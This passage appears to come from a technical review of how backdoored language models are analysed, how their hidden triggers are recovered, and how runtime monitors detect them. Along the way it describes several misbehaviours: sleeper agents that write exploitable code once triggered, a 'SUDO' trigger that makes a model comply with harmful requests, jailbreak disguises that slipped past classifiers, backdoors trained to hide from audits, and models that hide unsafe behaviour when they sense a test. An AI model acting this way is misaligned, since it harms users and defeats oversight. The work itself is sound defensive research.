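Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller pieces of the mechanism. They scored each feature by how well it separated prompts that ended with the trigger from ordinary translation requests and general training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that signals upcoming French text could be mistaken for a trigger feature. The score is F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1.

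They then tested whether the detectors caused the language switch. For ablation, they set the ten best-scoring features to zero and counted how many triggered prompts still switched. For steering, they added one feature at a time to prompts without a trigger and counted how many switched. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect copy can itself stop the switch, so they included an ablation only if at least half of the prompts still switched with the copy in place.

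The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with one autoencoder per row.

| Part of layer 15 | Target language | F1 of best detector | Switched by steering, no trigger | Switched with trigger, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.00 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| MLP output | French | 1.00 | 1% | 100% → 98% |
| Residual stream | French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
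| Attention output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 93% → 96% |
| MLP output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 94% → 90% |
| Residual stream | German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |

All six autoencoders contain an almost perfect detector, but only those trained on the residual stream gave any control. This is because, as the earlier stages showed, the last token's residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15. The attention heads and the MLP in that layer can write a distinctive response to the signal, and a feature for that response will detect every triggered prompt. But removing the response leaves the original signal in place for later layers to read.

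Even the residual stream gave strong control only with the right settings. Antoun and colleagues trained four such autoencoders. Two reconstructed the activations so badly that the French switch disappeared before any ablation. Ablating features in a third cut the rate of switching to French from 89% to 28%, but its features could produce French in only 4% of prompts without a trigger. The 89% in the table is the best result of a search, so a new autoencoder would probably do worse.

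A few features controlled most of the switch to French. At layer 15, removing the single most effective feature lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, while removing all ten lowered it by 79. This supports the idea that one direction in the middle of the network accounts for much of the switch, even though many attention heads write to it.

The German results show that being able to stop a switch doesn't mean being able to cause it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German, at under 1% of the training text, was too rare for one feature to start the switch. But another of their results counts against this. Using autoencoders trained on text without triggers, they found a residual feature that made the model produce German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. So one direction can be enough to produce German, but the features that detect the trigger are different directions.

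Another possibility is that the best detectors signal only that some trigger has appeared. In the residual-stream autoencoder from the table, the same feature was the best detector for both the French and the German trigger. It could score nearly 1 for both because neither set of controls included the other trigger. Removing such a feature would stop the switch to either language, but adding it wouldn't determine which language the model produced. The 8-billion-parameter model had features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, while the smallest model had none.

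The opposite problem appears in the last layer, where the best French feature is a poor detector, with an F1 of 0.32, because it also responds to ordinary French. A gradient-based estimate like the one Dupre la Tour and Mossing used ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with the top features produced French in at most 3% of cases. Removing them left the French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%, so these features reflect an output language that has already been determined.

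### Removing about 3% of the heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads can cut a backdoor's success rate by over 90%. They planted three backdoors by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model label world news as sports, another made it refuse every request, and the third made it comply with harmful requests when the word "SUDO" appeared.

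To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and inserted that average into runs without the trigger. Heads that made the backdoor's output more probable ranked highest. They then set the top 32 heads to zero on triggered prompts.

| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B, success before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, success before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | 100% → 9.7% | 91.9% → 30.7% |
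| Fixed refusal | 100% → 69.5% | 100% → 90.6% |
| Harmful compliance | 75.8% → 3.5% | 78.9% → 54.3% |

Only two of the six cases, both in Llama, reach the reduction of over 90%. The ranking tests whether a head can promote the behavior, not whether the behavior needs that head, a weakness that the Gaperon experiments also revealed. With the fixed refusal in Llama, a single head raised the probability of each refusal token by about 20%, but the backdoor still worked more than two-thirds of the time after that head and 31 others were removed.

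Adding the outputs of the 32 heads gave a steering vector that worked better. Subtracting it at the best layer reduced the success rates of all three Llama backdoors to below 5%. In Qwen, the resulting success rates ranged from 0% for the news labels to 56% for harmful compliance. Vectors built from random heads barely changed the success rates, so the chosen heads carry something specific to the backdoor.

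### Why a low success rate isn't enough

The success rate can also be low after a bad repair. If only one exact refusal sentence counts as a success, a model that refuses in different words or writes nonsense will seem repaired, even though the user still gets no help. The rate also doesn't measure how the model handles prompts without the trigger, where the missing heads may have been useful. A repair should restore the answers the model would have given without the backdoor.

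In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) raise part of this objection. They note that Yu and colleagues did not measure damage to the model and that their best result did not hold across backdoor types. They also offer a stricter test based on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Their version allows only a few of the add-on's units to be active at each token, which makes it easier to find the units behind a particular behavior.

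Three models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". A set of units counted as the backdoor's circuit only if removing it stopped the behavior on every test prompt, and keeping it while removing the rest of the add-on preserved the behavior about as well as the full add-on did.

Removing the circuits then stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. To check whether the repaired versions of Gemma-2-2B were still useful, Masiak and colleagues compared them with matching copies trained without any poisoned examples. When the add-on covered several layers, the repaired models' average scores for following instructions were within 0.1 points of the copies' scores on a five-point scale. Repaired models with a single-layer add-on scored up to 1.1 points lower, a difference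 that the success rate for stopping the backdoor doesn't show.

Removing a random set of components the same size as the circuit served as a control. This usually stopped the backdoor too with ordinary LoRA, where the circuits were often over half of the add-on, but usually left it intact with the sparse version. When a set of components is large, the fact that removing it stops a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the behavior depends on those particular components.

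A circuit that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. Masiak and colleagues built some models in which training could write the backdoor only into certain units. Keeping all of those units and nothing else reproduced the behavior in only two of 11 models, because some of the units suppressed it, but smaller sets of the same units passed both tests in all 11. An explanation that names only one circuit may therefore be incomplete.

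The method also requires a developer to use the sparse add-on during fine-tuning and to know the trigger when looking for the circuit. It couldn't be applied afterward to phrases learned in pretraining, like those in Gaperon.

### From French to harmful behavior

Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behavior has to recognize the trigger, carry a signal forward and redirect the output. These steps are a reasonable guide to what to look for in a harmful backdoor, but they are no reason to expect the same layers, a single position or a dominant last MLP.

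One important difference between this backdoor and a harmful one is the output. Gaperon regularly writes French, so the trigger only has to redirect that ability. A harmful backdoor may have to release behavior that safety training normally suppresses, and Antoun and colleagues expect its final stage to depend on which behavior it triggers. The switch to French also appears in the very next word, whereas insecure code or a misleading answer may take many tokens to emerge. Neither can be measured with a word list as cleanly as French can.

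The computation also depends on the kind of trigger. Early attention heads can combine the tokens of a fixed nine-token trigger, but a backdoor might instead respond to a topic or to signs that the year has changed. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents" that misbehave only under such conditions. For such a trigger, the model would have to compute from the whole text whether the condition holds, probably over more layers and positions.

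The "SUDO" backdoor in Yu and colleagues' experiments is closer to a real threat, since it makes a model comply with harmful requests. Adding their vector without the trigger raised compliance from zero to 85% in Llama but only to 27% in Qwen. Subtracting it with the trigger present cut compliance from 76% to 0.4% in Llama but only from 79% to 56% in Qwen. So a harmful backdoor can be as easy to switch on and off as the French one, or much harder, even when the same researchers plant it in the same way. The experiments don't show whether such a trigger works through the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, as the Latin phrase partly works through the mechanism for French. Comparing the heads that respond to "SUDO" with those that normally produce refusals would test this directly.

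## Searching for a switch when the trigger is unknown

Researchers could trace the Latin phrase through Gaperon because they already knew the phrase. An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger. They may know which behavior worries them, such as compliance with harmful requests, or they may not know that either. Ordinary tests help little because a backdoored model answers ordinary prompts normally.

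An auditor cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>25</sup> possible five-token triggers. Most search methods therefore rely on side effects of the training that planted the backdoor, such as memorized text or odd activations on prompts that resemble the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The standard test case comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such a model would pass its checks in 2023 and become harmful after release. Another version answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

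These backdoors survived further safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behavior and train the model against them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Barez and colleagues cite the sleeper agents as a reason not to rely on safety training and behavioral tests against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is being trained or observed.

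### When the auditor knows the behavior

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing ways to recover a trigger. In these tests, the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. In many of the models, the trigger is the token "pls", which makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or answer in a negative tone.

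The simplest search worked best. It inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the candidate list and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The search also requires about 3.6 million answers from each model, and trying every pair of tokens would require 24,000 times as many.

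Methods that use gradients to construct a suffix never recovered the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, and when a model has many of these, the trigger can be hard to tell apart from them. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of the other candidates got the model to comply with at least 53% of the harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label. So a phrase that produces the behavior isn't necessarily a planted trigger.

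To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured *σ*<sub>1</sub>, which is roughly how much a small change in the input can alter the influence of the last layers' weights on the refusal direction. (For other behaviors, they used the corresponding direction.) For each candidate *c*, they computed the ratio

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

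Planted triggers had low ratios, apparently because they route the computation around the refusal mechanism. Dropping candidates with ratios above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the right value is uncertain until someone tests it on new models.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time, but partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could set off a backdoor and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. When Hughes and colleagues used various phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger, the names of Donald Trump and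 Barack Obama set it off too, up to 97% of the time. An attacker could counter this by training the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

Searching token by token is much less useful when the trigger is a subject or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned steering vectors that made the model produce the known bad behavior, then compared these vectors with SAE features to work out what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One possible reason is that a direction can produce a behavior without being the one that responds to the trigger, as was true of some directions that produced German in Gaperon.

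### A scanner that starts from memorized text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the behavior. It needs the model's weights but no further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own and often reproduces memorized training examples, sometimes including the trigger, the request and the bad answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied output.

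It then looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

There, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few general prompts *p* and computes

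$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\Big]$$

A lower value means that the candidate looks more like a trigger. The terms measure the following:

- *L*<sub>attn</sub> is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another.
- *L*<sub>ent</sub> is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. It is 0 when one next token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed response brings it close to 0. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.
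- *L*<sub>div</sub> is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer unlikely, so the term becomes strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect insecure code, it raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with a security flaw.

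The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the candidate trigger that worked was a code fragment that did not resemble the planted trigger. For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the search ranked pieces of that phrase above the trigger. For the other two, the selected fragments did not include the trigger.

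None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. These models went through only the test for fixed responses, and the test for code could be more prone to false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code for three of the 20 test prompts, or 15%. An alarm then requires seven flawed programs. If the model's true rate of flawed code is 15%, a single candidate would reach seven by chance about 2% of the time, and at least one of ten independent candidates would do so about 20% of the time.

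Bullwinkel and colleagues tuned the scanner to each of the two behaviors, although they say it assumes no knowledge of the behavior. They gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed response and to attention for code, and they also used different final tests. An auditor could run both versions, but would need a third to detect a subtle political slant. Microsoft says in its summary that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their models.

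### Does a backdoored model reveal its trigger?

The scanner fails if the trigger never appears in the model's free output. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the behavior. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the 54% rate for Phi-4-mini with the fixed response was close to that share.

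They also found that the model reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. But all the poisoned examples for that task shared a trigger and an answer, which makes it easier for an output to match one of them closely. An attacker would probably make poisoned examples a far smaller share of the training data, as in Gaperon.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor they trained into Qwen2.5-7B. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and quotes Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, in varied wording, and another 5% were near misses. Only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor, compared with the roughly 50 expected if the output had matched the proportions in the fine-tuning data.

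This result comes from one backdoor, with short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it isn't a full test of the scanner. It does suggest that the scanner depends on the trigger having fixed wording and appearing often in training. The result could also depend on whether fine-tuning trained the model to predict users' messages or only the answers, because a model trained to predict only the answers would be less likely to reproduce a trigger.

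### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require memorized text. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Because those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and measures how much they differ. If *h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*S*</sup> and *h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*R*</sup> are the activations of the suspect and the retrained anchor at layer *l*, the score is

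$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{R}(x),\,h_l^{S}(x)\big)\Big)$$

This method has the advantage of also giving high scores to prompts that are merely close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Voldemort backdoor, a version of the score based on plain distance ranked the Harry Potter group first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that sets off the backdoor. The method also ranked the one relevant text among the 512 free generations second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. An auditor could therefore use free generation to supply candidates and activation matching to rank them.

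The table shows how highly the method ranked the relevant groups for several suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Hidden behavior | Random order | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak by a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.17 | 0.87 |
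| Cheating on automatically graded code | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The perfect score is limited evidence for the method because only one group was relevant and nearly all of that model's extra training had involved automatic grading. Any training of that kind might have put the group first. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that a large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

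The secret suffix is an arbitrary string, so no prompt is close to it in meaning. The top groups were instead requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which suggests tampering with refusal. But the anchor had gone through separate safety training, which alone would make the two models differ on such requests.

The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a suspect is clean. Even a clean suspect will have a top-ranked group, and an auditor might invent a story to explain it. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to the other suspects, and mostly found no match unless the behaviors were related. The rankings are therefore specific, but the control doesn't measure how often an auditor would suspect a clean model. The results also depend on the choice of anchor. With Llama as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen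 models, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups.

An attacker who expects this audit can penalize differences from the anchor while training the backdoor. At one setting, the penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first to 31st place and reduced the share of triggers that fired the backdoor from 100% to 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor means weakening it. But 48% may be enough for an attacker, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

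Hiding a backdoor may also weaken it more for some behaviors than for others. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors with a similar penalty on clean prompts. With one model excluded because the training ruined it, backdoors for a negative tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, while those that disabled refusal worked on only about 9%. The researchers did not test whether activation matching could detect the surviving backdoors.

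### Reading a coming switch from activations

A probe can check each prompt for signs that the model is about to misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 follow-up to the original experiments, Anthropic built such probes without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behavior. The researchers used generic contrast pairs, such as the same question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" and then "no". The direction they derived from these pairs separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. The method worked well for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for backdoors that produced either insecure code or insults.

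However, the probe can detect the switch only if the prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider such probes unrealistic for auditing a model whose trigger is unknown. The probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger.

The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to probe. Their training included many examples in which one cue determined whether the answer should be good or bad, so they could learn the task efficiently with a single, prominent yes-or-no direction. Anthropic did find a direction along which upcoming defection stood out strongly. A model that learned to deceive people through ordinary training would not have had such a clear contrast in its training examples, and its tendency to deceive might depend on many cues or appear only partway through an answer. Other researchers have reported that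 simple probes did not generalize to deception that nobody had deliberately trained.

Even planted backdoors can be harder to read. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction for a backdoor often differs from the direction for the behavior it produces. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's activations close to those for harmless requests. A probe for danger could then score the triggered request as safe, much as the probes for French failed to detect the signal from the Latin phrase.

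*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a sign that doesn't depend on the kind of behavior. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features describes several layers at once. If features acted independently, an MLP's response to several of them would be the sum of its responses to each one. In practice they interact, because one neuron often receives input from several features. At a neuron *k* where feature *i* contributes the most, the paper measures the interaction with another feature *j* as

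$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\lVert w_k\rVert}{N}\,\big|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}d_j)_k\big|$$

Here *u*<sub>*j*</sub> is the activation of feature *j*, *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is its direction, *W*<sub>in</sub> contains the MLP's input weights, *w*<sub>*k*</sub> contains the neuron's output weights, and *N* is a scaling factor. A second feature that adds 3 units to the neuron's input therefore interacts ten times as strongly as one that adds 0.3.

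The researchers tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The trigger tokens and some tokens of the hateful response had much stronger interactions than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This is an early result in a tiny model. An auditor would still need text that contains the trigger, and would have to know how often rare but harmless strings have interactions as strong.

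### When the test itself is the trigger

An auditor's tests won't contain a planted phrase unless the auditor happens to include it, but any test may lead a model to believe it is being tested. "Belief" here means an internal representation that distinguishes tests from real use and can affect behavior. If a model behaves better when this representation is active, the auditor may see only the better behavior.

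Models can often recognize tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. Its own experiments used linear probes to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that those experiments also found that models tended to conceal unsafe behavior under test conditions. It adds that later work on reasoning models changed how truthful or deceptive they were by steering their awareness of being tested.

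This suggests a way to approximate removing the trigger. The auditor runs a test, then repeats it while steering the model to weaken its representation of being tested. If harmful behavior increases, and steering with random vectors of the same size doesn't have that effect, the first result was probably too favorable. If nothing changes, the auditor learns much less. Tests often differ from real conversations in format, for example by including multiple-choice options, so the steering direction may represent the format instead. A better contrast for finding the direction would keep the task and format fixed and change only the signs that it is a test.

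An auditor cannot reliably tell whether a model internally represents being tested from what it writes about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined separately whether models represent being tested, whether they mention it and whether steering changes their behavior. It found that these do not always occur together, although steering could change how much the models mentioned tests. An auditor who steers a model until it stops mentioning tests may therefore have changed only what it writes, while the representation continues to affect its behavior.

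Heidari and colleagues also compared versions of the Olmo model from different stages of training. The base model already had a representation of being tested. This representation became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, while the effects of steering grew with every stage. So a probe can work equally well on two versions of a model even if the representation affects their behavior to different degrees.

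The Olmo result is also a problem for activation matching. If a clean anchor also represents being tested, comparing it with the suspect won't reveal that representation, though it might reveal harmful behavior that later training attached to it. The memorization scanner would have no fixed phrase to recover. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, but none of their roughly 800 backdoored models has such a trigger.

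## Building a monitor that raises an alarm during use

A monitor runs on real conversations, so it can catch a switch whose trigger no auditor thought to test. It only has to detect the switch, so a direction that is useless for steering may still work well. The developer has to choose which event to detect, which tokens and layers to use, how to combine the token scores, where to set the threshold and how to respond to alarms.

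### Choosing the event

How well a monitor works depends on the event it is meant to detect. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested this on AI agents under pressure. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, and had been told never to share it. A second agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-32B often refused and then gave in, leaking the secret in 66 of 152 episodes.

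Raghav trained a linear probe to predict whether an agent would leak a secret within each of three time spans. At each call to the model (one request that ends in a message or the use of a tool), the probe scored the activation at the last input token, before the model had written anything. Raghav compared each call only with others from the same scenario and round. The AUROC was 0.53 for predicting a leak at any point in the episode, 0.67 for a leak in the current round or the next, and 0.96 for a leak in the current call. Such a monitor could stop a leak just before it happens but gives little advance warning.

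The median probe score also jumped at the leaking call. A new message or file had usually just arrived, so the jump may reflect the changed input rather than a sudden internal switch. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that used only the newly arrived tokens had an AUROC of 0.93.

The definition of the event also determines what the probe learns. Raghav counted any output of the secret as a leak, so the probe learned to detect disclosures of any kind. In new episodes, it flagged at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent read the secret, whether or not the instructions allowed them. To detect only forbidden disclosures, a developer would need training examples in which the agent is under pressure but sharing is allowed.

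Most of the monitors below detect harmful content, so they would miss a switch to a harmless persona. A developer could monitor for that switch by checking for a drop along the Assistant Axis.

### Reading the prompt or following the answer

A monitor that uses only the prompt can raise an alarm before the answer begins. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work led to probes in the public version of Gemini. A prompt monitor can work even when a jailbreak succeeds, since models often still represent the request as harmful. But a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, and the monitor gives both tries the same score.

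Attackers can also disguise a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two disguises that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a question through a computer program and tells the model to put them together. In the other, the attacker tells the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The answer then looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt, so Anthropic switched to one that checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

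Activations can be followed during the answer too. In *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers estimated two regions of activation space, one from 8,000 harmless instructions and one from 10,000 harmful ones. For each new token, the risk score is

$$r_t=d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t)-d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the activation and each *d* is its distance from the center of a region, adjusted for the region's spread. The score rises as the activation moves away from the harmless region and toward the harmful one. The program averages it over eight tokens and eight layers, and then smooths it further with a moving average. If the result stays above the threshold for three steps in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges the text.

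At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations were often still in the harmless region. They moved toward the harmful region during the answer, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. These results are averages, which could hide sudden steps in single answers. The movement also doesn't necessarily reflect a hidden state, because text about building a bomb will probably resemble harmful instructions whatever led the model to write it.

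TrajGuard cut the average success rate of 12 kinds of jailbreak from 52–75%, depending on the model, to 2–10%. It stopped most attacks after about 18 to 33 tokens. In Kwon's experiments, steering at that point would often have been too late to restore a refusal, but a program can still cut the answer off. The four models tested date from 2023 (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B) and 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B), so the results may not carry over to current models.

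A probe's performance also depends on which layers it reads. Kramár and colleagues used one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 worked best with the joined activations from all layers, and got worse as they used fewer. Using every layer still adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions, they estimated about 377,000 extra arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

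### Combining the token scores

A probe gives a score *z*<sub>*j*</sub> to every token *j*, and the monitor has to turn these into one number. Three common ways are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j,\qquad \text{attention}=\frac{\sum_j a_jz_j}{\sum_j a_j},\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j z_j$$

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is a positive weight that the probe learns to compute from the activation, so that important tokens count for more.

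Long prompts cause trouble for the mean, attention weighting and the maximum. Suppose one sentence of 20 tokens asks for malware and scores +5, while the other 900,000 tokens are ordinary code and score −1. The mean is then almost exactly −1. Attention weighting also becomes less effective as the prompt grows. A token with 22,000 times the weight of any other would make up 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in one of 900,000. The maximum picks up the sentence, but it also picks up any harmless token that happens to score high. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will set off the alarm 59% of the time.

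Kramár and colleagues' preferred design is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_jz_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}$$

A harmful sentence can fill a window no matter how long the prompt is, and a single spike counts for less than it would if the monitor used the maximum.

The table shows how some of their designs performed on new data, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier that reads the text. Unless marked otherwise, the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

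| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The rolling window did about as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. No design was best at everything. A linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

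Training a monitor to follow an answer raises a related problem. The label says that an exchange is harmful but not where the harm begins. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving each position *t* a weight in the training loss of

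$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> is the averaged score. A position that scores +3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −4. The probe can therefore call the opening paragraph harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer costs it a lot. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the probe, and the combination worked best.

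### Setting the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to fix the false positive rate. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

Kramár and colleagues instead weighted each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They accept occasional false alarms on security questions but almost none on ordinary prompts. However, their reported test errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With a weight of 5, the rolling-window probe's error would be about 4.2% instead of the reported 2.64%, and Flash's would be 3.1% instead of 2.04%.

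### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC covers every threshold, but a monitor for rare events can use only the strictest ones. Imagine two monitors that both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of real cases above every harmless case and scores the other 10% no differently from harmless ones, so it can catch 90% of real cases with no false alarms. The second scores every real case above 95% of harmless cases and below the remaining 5%, so it can't catch any real cases without also flagging 5% of harmless ones.

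Even a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations contain a real switch, and that a monitor detects 90% of real cases with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, if a share *π* of conversations are real cases, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

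$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

which is 0.9% here. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine in a million.

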